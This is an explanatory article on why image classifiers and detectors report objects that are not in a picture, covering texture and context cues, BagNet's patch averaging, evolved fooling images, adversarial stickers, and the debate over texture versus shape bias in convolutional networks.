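# Why image recognition systems see objects that are not there: local patterns and false detections

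## What does it mean for an image recogniser to see something that is not there?

An image recognition program takes in a picture and reports what it shows. It can miss an object that is in the picture or report one that is not. Reporting an absent object is usually called a false detection, though many researchers call it a "hallucination". These errors often happen because part of the picture contains a pattern that appeared with the reported object in the photographs the program learned from, and that pattern alone is enough to produce the label.

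In a well-known case from 2018, Janelle Shane, an optics research scientist who writes the blog AI Weirdness, ran landscape photographs through Microsoft Azure's computer vision service, which returns a caption and a list of tags. The service tagged sheep on green land where there were none. Shane enlarged the first picture and checked all of it for sheep. She knew that sheep had been near the scene of the second, but none were in the frame. She reported that the same thing happened with every landscape of that type. Nautilus' *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018), a reprint of the post, also gives her examples of the reverse error, in which the service failed to recognise real sheep outside their usual pasture setting, labelling sheep indoors as cats, sheep in someone's arms as dogs, and orange sheep as flowers. Shane concluded that the service had attached the word to "a sort of treeless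 grassiness". She did not say how many pictures she tried, so her report shows that the error recurred but not how common it was.

The other case comes from *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…* (Khurshudov, 2015). Khurshudov gave CaffeNet, a freely available network, a photograph of a leopard-print sofa, and it returned "predicted class: 290", the label number for a big cat. He reports that commercial services did no better, although for at least one of them he had turned the sofa on its side. He suggests that the network learned to tell big cats apart by their coats. A jaguar has large rosettes with a black spot inside, a leopard has smaller rosettes, and a cheetah has plain spots. These patterns are far easier for a program to use than jaw size, and the training pictures include too few spotted sofas to penalise the shortcut. In a collection of 99 leopards and one sofa, a rule that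 always answers "leopard" is wrong 1% of the time. Khurshudov calls this explanation a guess, and a single sofa is not enough to confirm it.

Both systems are old, and neither result is evidence of what a current product would output for the same picture. CaffeNet is a convolutional network, and in such networks it is fairly easy to trace how a patch of spots leads to a confident label.

### From pixels to a label

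*Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), uses a picture of 32 by 32 pixels as an example. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the picture is a block of 3,072 numbers. A filter is a smaller block, here 5 × 5 × 3, whose 75 numbers are called weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant. The result is a single number, which is high when the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. The network then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation. A filter of width K fits into a picture of width W in W − K + 1 positions, so the results form a grid of 28 by 28. This grid is called a feature map, and it shows how strongly one feature is present at each position. Each filter produces its own map, so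 six filters produce six maps.

A filter uses the same weights at every position in the image, so one that responds to a black spot gives the same number for that spot on an animal's flank and on a cushion.

A second layer of filters reads the feature maps instead of the pixels, after a simple function has set all negative values to zero. Each number in this layer depends on more of the picture than a number in the first. Five neighbouring 5-by-5 patches, each one pixel further along, span nine pixels, so each number's receptive field (the area of the original picture that can affect it) measures 9 by 9. The field grows with every layer. According to Li and colleagues, filters in the first layer often learn to detect edges at various angles and contrasts of colour, while deeper layers tend to detect larger structures such as eyes or letters. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional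 Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) presented a way of displaying what the middle layers respond to, and wrote that there was no clear understanding of why these networks performed so well.

Pooling shrinks the maps by replacing each small block of values with its maximum or average, and many networks finish by averaging each map over the entire picture. This final average preserves how much of a feature was present but not where it was, which is one way scattered patches can be detected as an object. The network then computes a weighted sum of the pooled numbers for each class, a raw score called the logit. The notes for the same course, Stanford CS231n, describe the whole network as a single function from raw pixels to class scores, and no stage of it separately checks that all the parts of an animal are present.

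The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. For a class i with logit z_i,

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network knows three classes and gives a spotted sofa the logits 6 for jaguar, 4 for leopard and 2 for sofa. The probabilities come to about 87%, 12% and 2%. Now subtract 5 from each logit, so that they are 1, −1 and −3. The probabilities do not change at all, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. A confidence of 87% thus means that jaguar came out well ahead of the other entries on the list. It does not mean that the picture holds strong evidence of a jaguar, and if nothing on the list fits, the probabilities still add up to one.

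The weights come from training. A procedure runs labelled photographs through the network, compares the output with the label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Much of this research uses photographs from ImageNet, a large database that Jia Deng and colleagues introduced in 2009 and that arranges its categories in a hierarchy. The version used in the ImageNet competition has 1,000 classes. AlexNet, a convolutional network closely related to CaffeNet, became well known for its results in that competition in 2012. An ImageNet class label applies to the whole photograph. If most photographs of sheep also show grass, nothing in the training procedure identifies which of the two the label refers to, and weights that respond to grass also reduce the error.

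Li and colleagues date the dominance of convolutional networks to roughly 2012 to 2020, and that of transformers to 2021 onward. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and computes, at each layer, how much each patch should draw on every other patch, so distant parts of the picture can affect one another from the first layer. But it still learns from labelled or captioned pictures, so it picks up whatever happens to occur together in them.

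### What the program hands back

How an absent object appears in the output depends on the system. A classifier gives labels for the picture as a whole, with no position. In a softmax classifier, the labels compete for scores that must add up to one, so some label has to score highest even when none fits, and the result is sometimes nonsense. This does not explain the sheep labels. *Does anyone have a picture of sheep in a really unusual place?* (Lexica, 2018), a forum thread on Shane's post, includes Azure's raw output for a painting of Jesus holding a lamb, pasted in by a participant. The tags included "person" at 0.98 and "cellphone" at 0.87. Those two scores add up to more than one, so the service was evidently scoring each tag separately and could have given "sheep" a low score on an empty hillside.

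An object detector returns boxes, each with a label and a score, and discards those that score below a threshold set by the user. Lowering the threshold makes the detector find more of the objects that are present but also report more that are absent, so a false detection rate applies only to the threshold at which it was measured. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a detector called OWLv2 on photographs of familiar things, before and after they had edited out one part. At the default threshold, OWLv2 found the part in 47.4% of the originals and correctly did not report it in 83.8% of the edited pictures. When they lowered the threshold until OWLv2 found the part in 80.5% of the originals, its accuracy on the edited pictures fell to 41.5%.

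A vision-language model takes a picture and a question or instruction as input and answers in text. Its false detection is a sentence or a choice from a list of answers, usually without a bounding box or confidence score. The question itself may name the absent object.

### Texture and shape in a rose

Khurshudov blames texture, and much of the research on false detections is about whether "texture" is the right word. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) defines texture as repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail. It defines shape as the information in contours and spatial arrangement, both locally, in an object's parts, and globally, in its outline. It treats colour separately.

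In a rose, for example, the texture is the velvety surface and densely repeated folds, which would look much the same in any close-up of the bloom. The local shape is the curled edge of a petal, a thorn, or the toothed edge of a leaf. The global shape is the whole flower on its stem, with the petals wrapped around a centre and the leaves below.

Burgert and colleagues alter images to separate these cues. Cutting a photograph of the rose into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the tiles destroys the flower's outline but keeps many petals and leaves intact. With a 6-by-6 grid, the tiles are about 37 pixels wide at the image size they used, and the cuts also run through the petals, but the surface detail inside each tile is unchanged. In contrast, a smoothing filter that preserves strong edges removes most of the velvety texture and keeps the contours. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the cues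 can never be fully separated. One petal edge is local shape, but fifty overlapping petal edges begin to look like a repeated pattern, so one researcher may attribute a result to texture and another may attribute it to local shape.

### Three causes that are easy to confuse

Texture and shape are properties of the object itself, but a false detection can start from something that doesn't resemble the object. For example, a system might wrongly report a rose in three pictures, for a different reason each time. One shows crumpled red silk, whose folds resemble petals. Another shows an empty, narrow vase on a table laid for two. The third shows a thorny stem with leaves but no bloom.

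The silk stands for a pattern that resembles the object's surface. The documented example is the leopard-print sofa, which is clear because nothing else in a living room suggests a jaguar.

With the vase, the evidence is another object or a scene that usually appears with the reported object. Shane's hillsides are another example, as is the label "hummingbird" for a picture of red flowers. Her summary combines two causes, patches of fur-like texture and "a bunch of green", which fits her photographs with sheep better than the empty ones. We can't tell from her pictures whether rough grass or pale stone provided something like fur on the empty hillsides. *Seeing What Is Not There* (Sun and Jacobs, 2017) shows that context alone can be enough to predict an object. It describes a convolutional network that was trained to ignore objects and use only their context, and that learned to predict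 where an object ought to be even when none was present. Sun and Jacobs compared its predictions with object detections to find street corners that lacked curb ramps, the small slopes that let wheelchairs cross. Their method works because it keeps the prediction from context separate from the detection. An ordinary recogniser combines both kinds of evidence into one score, so nobody can tell from the score which kind produced it.

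Some false detections come from an expectation about a part. The larger object really is in the picture, but the system reports a missing part that such objects nearly always have. To test this, Guo and colleagues removed one part from each of 118 photographs, mostly with an image-editing model and otherwise by hand, and checked every edit by eye. They then asked ten vision-language models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The models were right 93.2% to 98.3% of the time on the untouched photographs, but only 44.1% to 75.4% of the time on the edited ones, where four of the ten scored below 50%. In one case, a model cropped the picture to inspect an aircraft's tail. The crop plainly showed that the horizontal stabiliser was missing, but the model answered that the crop had cut it off.

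Guo and colleagues think models find it harder to notice that an object lacks an essential part than that a scene lacks a common item, because a bathroom without a toothbrush is ordinary and an aeroplane without engines is not. Their results are consistent with this idea but don't prove it. The right answer was always "visible" for the original pictures and "not visible" for the edited ones, so a model biased towards answering yes would produce a similar pattern. Two models' higher scores on an existing hallucination test, RH-Bench, are some evidence against that explanation. Gemini 3 Flash scored 86.0% there and 70.3% on the missing parts, and Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 75.6% and 47.5%. But the two tests use different pictures and questions, and Guo and colleagues present their small set only as a demonstration that the problem exists, not as a measure of how widespread it is.

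Studies of false detections do not cover these causes evenly. Experiments that swap, blur or shuffle parts of a picture mostly test the effect of the object's own surface and shape. Tests of vision-language models have mostly concerned scenes and objects that usually appear together, such as a ski slope without a skier or a juice stall without cups. A finding about one cause does not carry over to the others. For example, a network that did not use fur as a cue could still tag sheep on an empty hillside.

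## How can scattered patches add up to a confident label?

The label on the leopard-print sofa suggests that a network can name an animal from its coat alone. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested how far this can go by building a network that uses only small patches of an image. They called it BagNet, after the "bag of features" method that was common before deep networks replaced it. That method counted the small visual elements in a picture and ignored where they were, much as a program might guess a document's subject by counting its words.

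BagNet turns a picture into a label in four steps.

1. It computes 2,048 numbers that describe each small square patch. There are versions with patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide, for pictures 224 pixels wide.
2. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, it takes a weighted sum of those numbers. Every patch now has its own score for every class.
3. It averages each class's scores over all the patches. This average is the logit for the class.
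4. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

If s_c(i) is the score of patch i for class c, and there are N patches, the logit is

z_c = (1/N) Σ_i s_c(i).

Swapping two patches doesn't change the sum, so BagNet's label doesn't depend on where the patches are. BagNet can detect that petals surround a centre only if the whole flower fits inside one patch.

Brendel and Bethge built BagNet from ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, by replacing most of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters. A 1-by-1 filter uses only one position in the feature maps, so this change keeps the receptive field from growing beyond the chosen patch width. Like BagNet, ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps and takes a weighted sum, but each number in its average can depend on far more of the picture.

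A 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of the picture, and a 17-pixel patch about 0.6%. BagNet still reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet with the larger patches and 80.5% with the smaller ones, about the same as AlexNet. Older bag-of-features methods had reached at most 75%. Top-5 accuracy is a lenient measure that counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the five highest scores, so a leopard would count as correct even if jaguar and cheetah both scored higher. The results still show that small patches are usually enough to place the correct label in the top five.

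Each logit is an average over patches, so you can easily find the patches that raised it most, including patches from pictures of something else. Fingers against a greenish background raise the score for the tench, a large fish, because ImageNet's photographs of tench typically show someone holding one up. Typewriter keys raise the score for handheld computers. BagNet labelled one photograph of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple, and the patches that contributed most showed the green edges of cucumber pieces. VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network, also got that photograph wrong.

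### A rose on a seven-by-seven grid

An example with invented numbers shows how averaging can favour a pattern over the object itself. Suppose that a network like BagNet sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, one of which is "rose", and divides each picture into a seven-by-seven grid of 49 cells. For simplicity, let the other 999 classes always have a logit of 0. Since exp(0) = 1, the confidence in "rose" is exp(z) / (exp(z) + 999), where z is the rose logit.

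In a photograph of a real rose, the bloom fills 12 cells, and each of them scores 30. The other 37 cells show a blurred garden and score 0. The mean score is 360/49, or about 7.35, and its exponential is about 1,550. The network labels the image a rose with a confidence of about 61%.

In a photograph of fabric with crumpled, petal-like folds, no part looks much like a rose, so each of the 49 cells scores only 9. The mean is therefore 9, its exponential is about 8,103, and the confidence is about 89%.

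| Picture | Cells with the pattern | Score in each | Mean over 49 cells | Confidence in "rose" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rose | 12 | 30 | 7.35 | 61% |
| Fabric filling the frame | 49 | 9 | 9.00 | 89% |
| Fabric in about half the frame | 25 | 9 | 4.59 | 9% |

The fabric gets the higher confidence although each of its cells scores less than a third as much as a rose cell. Its advantage depends on how much of the frame it fills. With the pattern in 25 cells instead of 49, the logit falls by about half but the confidence falls from 89% to 9%, because softmax exponentiates the logits. To reach 50%, the rose logit has to equal the natural logarithm of 999, about 6.9, which takes 38 cells of fabric. In a network that only averages, a weak resemblance therefore has to cover most of the picture to produce a confident false detection.

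The example also depends on the other classes scoring zero. If one of them were "quilt", and the fabric also scored 9 in every cell for it, rose and quilt would get about 47% each.

### How closely ordinary networks resemble BagNet

Brendel and Bethge found that BagNet's logits correlated with VGG-16's at 0.70 for 9-pixel patches, 0.79 for 17-pixel patches and 0.88 for 33-pixel patches, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They treat this as only a first hint, because two networks can reach similar answers in different ways. So they also tested whether ordinary networks share BagNet's two defining properties, that the position of a patch doesn't matter and that the effects of separate patches add up.

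Researchers tested whether the position of features matters by using a program that scrambles a photograph into a texture while roughly preserving its local features. People find many of the scrambled images very hard to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The program doesn't work with ResNets or with DenseNets, another family of deep networks, and nobody fully understands why, so the result can't be assumed to hold for them.

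Covering parts of a picture tests whether a network adds up evidence from separate patches. In BagNet, covering several well-separated patches at once lowers the logit by exactly the sum of the drops from covering each one alone. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five loose wheels would therefore give such a network more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle, because the frame and saddle don't change what the wheels contribute. To test other networks, they covered about a quarter of each picture with a regular pattern of plain squares and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. VGG-16 showed little interaction between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

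Another comparison gave a similar ranking. Covering the 100 small squares that most influenced the 17-pixel BagNet, about an eighth of the picture, lowered VGG-16's average confidence in its leading class to 0.15. For ResNet-152, a much deeper network, the average fell to 0.37. Both networks clearly rely on the patches that BagNet uses, but ResNet-152 depends on them less.

Besides ignoring where patches are, BagNet learns different features from its parent network, ResNet-50. *Shape or Texture* (2021) compares the two and finds that as the receptive field shrinks, more of the network's units encode texture and fewer encode shape. We therefore can't assume that ResNet-50 relies on texture as BagNet does.

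The later layers of an ordinary network can combine evidence from different parts of a picture in ways other than simple addition. Suppose that a is 1 when one part of the picture contains petals and 0 otherwise, and that b is 1 when another part contains a toothed leaf and 0 otherwise. A later unit can compute max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise, so it acts as a logical AND. Pooling by the maximum is closer to an OR, because once one position in a block has petals, petals at a second position add nothing. BagNet also sets negative values to zero, but only within a patch. It then averages across patches, so no patch can change what another contributes.

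Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, looked for this behaviour in 13 networks, also using a 7-by-7 grid. For each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred all but a few of the 49 patches and searched for the smallest sets of sharp patches that preserved at least 90% of the network's original confidence. These sets averaged 5.5 to 8.8 patches, depending on the network. Less than a fifth of the picture was usually enough, although the blurred patches still supplied some colour and rough outline.

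Jiang and colleagues then removed patches from these sets one at a time and counted the smaller combinations that kept at least half of the original confidence. VGG-19 and ResNet-50 had about 300 per photograph, while Swin-T, a transformer, had about 7,300. They conclude that the older networks work more like a list of alternatives, in which any one of several small groups of patches is enough for a confident label, but a group quickly loses its effect when patches are missing. Swin-T is closer to a sum, in which each missing patch lowers the confidence a little.

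Jiang and colleagues were surprised to find that the main cause was normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers between layers. When they replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation in one version of ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, the count fell from about 3,090 to 673, while the average size of the smallest sets hardly changed. They suggest that batch normalisation allows a few very strong features to dominate the result because it rescales each feature separately.

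Their counts are harder to interpret because they are based on confidence rather than logits, and softmax can make confidence fall steeply even when the patches' contributions to the logits simply add up. In the grid example, removing one of the 12 rose cells lowers the confidence from 61% to 46%, although nothing in that network works as an AND. The differences between networks are better evidence, because softmax applies to all of them.

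Some recent networks differ from BagNet much more clearly. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pairs of pictures, with both pictures in a pair made from the same 16 square pieces. In one pair, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network gets credit only if it labels both pictures correctly, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. BagNet stayed near chance, as expected of a network that ignores positions. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that learned from labelled photographs, got 23.6% of the pairs right. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size that learned from pictures paired with text, got 77.8%, although the two transformers are almost equally accurate on ImageNet.

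Doshi and colleagues also looked at how such networks do it. DINOv2-B, a transformer that learns from pictures without labels, got 61.1% of the pairs right. Its score dropped sharply when they let each patch in the middle layers draw only on its closest neighbours, but hardly changed when they cut off those neighbours and left the distant patches.

Patch averaging therefore approximates VGG-16 well and SigLIP poorly. But the anagrams test whether a network can use the arrangement of parts when nothing else separates two pictures, not whether it needs the right arrangement to give a label. SigLIP could tell the wolf from the elephant and still call a spotted sofa a leopard. Researchers also disagree about a separate question, which is whether texture or shape prevails when the two conflict.

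### Pictures evolved to score highly

If enough local evidence can produce a label, a picture that contains the evidence but no object should produce one too. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) had already made such pictures using a version of AlexNet. An evolutionary algorithm altered pictures at random, ran them through the network and kept the highest-scoring picture so far for each of the 1,000 classes. It repeated this thousands of times, each time altering the pictures it had kept.

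One version of the algorithm changed pixels independently, which produced something like television static. The other changed a small program that calculated each pixel's colour from its coordinates. A single change to the program could alter the entire picture, so this version tended to produce symmetry and repeated motifs.

The patterned pictures reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. The static reached only 21.59% after 20,000, though in 45 classes at least one picture passed 99%. On the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set, the network's median confidence was 60.3% overall, 86.7% where the label was right and 33.7% where it was wrong. The comparison is uneven because the algorithm selected its pictures for high confidence and nobody selected the photographs that way. Still, it shows that a user can't tell from a confidence of 88% whether the picture contains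 the object.

Many of the patterned pictures contained parts of the object named in the label, though few people would have guessed the labels. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues explain that evolution only had to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not the rest of the object.

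Many of these pictures repeated one motif many times. This could have been a side effect of the drawing method, so Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand and ran the pictures through the network again. In many cases the network's confidence fell slightly, which showed that the extra copies had been raising it. The researchers concluded that such networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects. A network that had learned the structure of a remote control should be less confident when a picture has far more rows of buttons than a real one.

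The grid example predicts small drops. Removing the pattern from four of the 49 fabric cells lowers the confidence from 89% to about 80%. If each cell had scored 14 instead of 9, removing the pattern from five cells would lower the confidence only from 99.9% to 99.7%. But the drops would also be small in a network where one copy is nearly enough for a confident label and further copies add little. Nguyen and colleagues don't report the average drop, and removing copies doesn't show whether their arrangement matters. The experiment supports the idea that repeated local evidence raises confidence, but it can't show that the network simply adds the evidence up.

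The evolved pictures might also depend on quirks of a single network. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training the same design twice from different random starting weights. On average, 64.4% of the pictures evolved for one network got the same top label from the other, but only 6.1% got that label from both with at least 99% confidence. About one picture in five kept its label between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs. So the pictures relied partly on features that several networks associate with a class, and partly on quirks of the network they evolved for, which an ordinary photograph is unlikely to match.

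### Why some known class always wins

A person could say that one of these pictures shows nothing in particular, but AlexNet's softmax always divides the full probability among its 1,000 classes. This only guarantees that the top class gets at least 0.1%. If the other 999 classes have logits of 0, the top class needs a logit of about 9.1 to reach 90% confidence.

Similar classes make it harder for any one to get that far ahead. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the evolved pictures did worst in the dog and cat classes, which are numerous in ImageNet. The study offers two possible explanations and doesn't decide between them. One is that a picture that scores highly for "Japanese spaniel" will also score highly for "Blenheim spaniel", so the two split the probability, like rose and quilt above. The other is that ImageNet contains more photographs of dogs and cats in total, which may have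 made the network harder to fool.

An obvious remedy is to give the network another possible answer. "Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" tested this by adding a class called "fooling images", filling it with evolved pictures, retraining the network, and then evolving new pictures against it. The results were very different on ImageNet and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

Retraining didn't help on MNIST. After the cycle had been repeated to produce 15 networks, the new class made up about a quarter of the training set, but evolution still produced unrecognisable pictures that the last network classified as digits, with a median confidence of 99.15%. On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median from 88.1% to 11.7%.

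Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the patterned pictures were easier for the network to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits. They also ran the retrained ImageNet network on 70 recognisable pictures that people had made with the same drawing method on a public website. It put 45 of them in the new class, so it had evidently learned what pictures made by this method look like. That helps it reject more pictures of the same kind, but gives no reason to expect it to reject a photograph of a leopard-print sofa.

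One explanation is that a classifier estimates the probability of each label given the picture, but not how likely such a picture is to occur at all. In doing so, it divides every possible arrangement of pixels among the classes it knows, and the share that goes to "starfish" may be vastly larger than the part that real photographs of starfish occupy. A picture can lie deep inside that share without looking anything like a starfish.

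Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a mathematical result of this kind. A ReLU is the function that sets negative values to zero. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input x:

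z_k = v_k · x + a_k.

Take almost any input and multiply all its values by a growing number α. Beyond some point, αx stays in the same region for good. The gap between the logits of classes k and j is then

α(v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j).

For the leading class, this gap keeps growing as α increases, so the confidence in that class approaches 100%. The proof requires that no two classes have the same v in the region, which is nearly always true of a trained network.

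Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. It requires α to be able to grow without limit, but pixel values only run from 0 to 1. The theorem also doesn't involve features such as fur or petals, and the winning class needn't resemble the input in any way.

They did find a related effect within the normal range of pixel values. They multiplied random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident, then cut the values back to between 0 and 1, which produced valid images, though not photographs. Networks with ordinary training were still more than 95% confident at least 98.7% of the time.

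Their tests on unfamiliar pictures are more relevant here. One network was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its average confidence was 94.9% on new pictures from the same set, 80.0% on house numbers and 73.8% on classrooms, although none of its ten labels was right for house numbers or classrooms. Hein and colleagues then trained a network to have low confidence on noise. Its average confidence fell to 26.3% on house numbers but was 74.5% on classrooms. Here, too, the protection depended on the kind of picture, which is a problem for any method meant to make classifiers reject unfamiliar pictures. These averages can't show whether local patterns caused the high confidence on classrooms.

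### One small patch against the whole scene

A high average can come from one small part of the picture. In the grid example, a score of 441 in one cell has the same effect as a score of 9 in all 49. Brown, Mané and colleagues showed something similar in ordinary networks in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG-16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, VGG-16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still there.

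A computer had designed the sticker's pattern to raise the score for "toaster" in many scenes, positions and sizes. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked much less well, so the network responded more strongly to the artificial pattern than to the object it was supposed to recognise, as the imaginary network did with the fabric.

Brown and colleagues think this results from how classifiers learn. A photograph may contain several things, but only one label counts as correct, so the network has to learn to pick out the most prominent item. The sticker works by being more prominent to the network than any real object. They did not test this interpretation by training a network differently.

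The sticker was designed to fool recognition systems, so its success does not show how often ordinary fabric and grass cause errors by accident. Even the sticker worked less well outside the conditions it was made for. When Brown and colleagues tried it on a commercial recognition app they had not used to design it, it had some effect, but only when it took up a large part of the picture.

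## Do networks go by texture, by local shape or by the whole object?

The toaster sticker and the evolved "starfish" show that a network can give a label without the object's outline, but they don't show which of the remaining cues it used. A scrap of leopard print has a colour, a repeating pattern and the curved edge of each rosette, and any of these could raise the score for a big cat. To separate such cues, researchers make pictures in which the cues conflict or one is missing. Using such pictures, one group concluded in 2018 that networks go by texture, another in 2025 that they go by local shape, and a third in 2026 that they rely more on texture than on shape.

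### Objects with the wrong surface

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) tested VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, on 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface of a different object. The pictures included a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball and a camel with zebra stripes. The network's first answer matched the shape for five pictures, the surface for four and neither for the other 31. For an aeroplane covered in otter fur, its first three answers were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook", in that order.

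VGG-19 gave the surface label a higher probability than the shape label in 23 of the 40 pictures and a lower one in 17. But the shape label had the higher probability for 14 of the 20 man-made objects and only three of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that this reflects which cue was reliable in training. Sofas can have any pattern of upholstery, while leopards' coats look much alike, so surface is a better guide to leopards than to sofas. That would also fit CaffeNet's answer to the leopard-print sofa. They also suggest that outline is less useful for recognising animals because it changes whenever they move, and that man-made objects may have distinctive small parts that animals lack.

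Other experiments removed the objects' usual surface instead of replacing it. On 20 photographs of glass figurines, neither VGG-19 nor AlexNet gave a correct first answer. A glass goose was labelled "web site" and a glass polar bear "can opener". The networks also got none of 40 outline drawings right. VGG-19's first or second answer was "envelope" for 14 of the drawings, most likely because they were thin black lines on white. It did better on solid black silhouettes, where the correct label was among its top five answers for 20 out of 40. When the silhouettes were red, the number fell to nine, and "fire engine" appeared among the answers for a red cannon.

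A black silhouette has no fur or spots, so VGG-19 must have used something in its contour. To find out what, Baker and colleagues changed the silhouettes in two ways. When they disrupted the overall shape but kept the local features, people's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as for ordinary silhouettes. When they changed the contour only locally, people had no difficulty, but the networks could no longer classify the objects. Baker and colleagues conclude that the networks had access to some local shape information but no global shape information. Their conclusion covers two early networks, and the visual anagrams show that some later ones can use the arrangement of an object's parts.

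All these pictures look very different from the photographs the networks were trained on, so a network might fail on a glass goose because it can't use shape, or because its training included hardly any pictures of that kind.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

To reduce this problem, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that have surface texture throughout, as photographs do. They used style transfer, which combines the contours of one picture with the surface pattern of another, to create cue conflicts such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 labelled that picture "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers.

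Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 categories such as bear, bottle and clock. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly, and combined these into 1,280 new images. Ten people saw each new image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture.

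| | Answers by shape | Answers by texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages leave out answers that matched neither of the two categories in the picture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the pictures were hard for both people and networks. VGG-16 therefore went by texture in 83% of the answers that matched one of the categories, not 83% of all the pictures.

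To check the result, they told another ten people to ignore the shape and answer by texture. These people still showed a substantial preference for shape. They also made a second set of pictures by filling silhouettes with texture, much as Baker and colleagues had done. The networks preferred texture there too, but less strongly, so the size of the preference depends on how the conflicting pictures are made.

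The answer also depends on what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a region whose statistics are the same throughout. By this definition, a shelf crowded with bottles is a texture, though a single bottle is not. Their texture pictures for many man-made categories show the object repeated side by side, each copy with its own complete outline. A network that classifies a bear made of bottles as "bottle" could therefore be responding to small whole bottles.

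Geirhos and colleagues attribute the preference for texture to the training pictures. BagNet could classify most of ImageNet from small patches, so training puts little pressure on a network to learn anything else. The team found that ResNet-50's share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81% when it was trained on pictures repainted in random artistic styles, so the same design can produce either preference. A similar network trained on Open Images, another large collection, also preferred texture, so the effect isn't limited to ImageNet.

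In 2020, Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith examined other parts of the training procedure. According to Burgert and colleagues' summary, the study found that texture bias comes mainly from the training objective and from augmentation, the random changes a training program makes to each picture, and that architecture matters less. For example, if augmentation blurs some of the training pictures, the network can't always use fine surface detail and has to learn cues that survive blurring.

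### Doubts about the conflict test

Burgert and colleagues have three objections to how Geirhos's group made and used the pictures. One is that the transferred "texture" also carries colour and pieces of contour. They give the example of a boat in the texture of chairs. If a network answers "chair", it could be responding to a fragment of a chair's outline.

They also object that style transfer adds texture to the background as well as the object. In a network that averages over positions, elephant skin that fills the frame could outweigh a cat's contours, as the fabric outweighed the rose, even if the network has no special preference for texture. The filled silhouettes avoid this problem because the texture stops at the object's edge. The preference for texture was weaker with those pictures, which is consistent with the objection, although Geirhos and colleagues consider them harder to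 interpret.

The remaining objection is that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have led them to match shapes when they were unsure. Geirhos's group told some people to answer by texture, but they used the same kind of icons, so that check can't rule this out. Burgert's group used written names in its own experiment but did not repeat the conflict test using names, so the effect of the icons is unknown.

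In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how recognisable each cue is by asking 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in pictures with conflicting cues. They then calculated how well the answers agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People often could not tell which object a texture was meant to come from, which may partly explain why they answered by shape.

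Kim and colleagues also criticise the scoring, because the test considers only a small set of labels. If a network's top three answers are rabbit, cat and dog, in that order, but only cat and dog are on the list, the test records "cat", although the network would normally report "rabbit". They instead scored a range of convolutional networks on all 1,000 ImageNet labels. On average, the first answer matched the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, compared with 20% and 30% with the short list. So with all the labels available, the first answer matched neither the shape nor the texture in about three quarters of the pictures.

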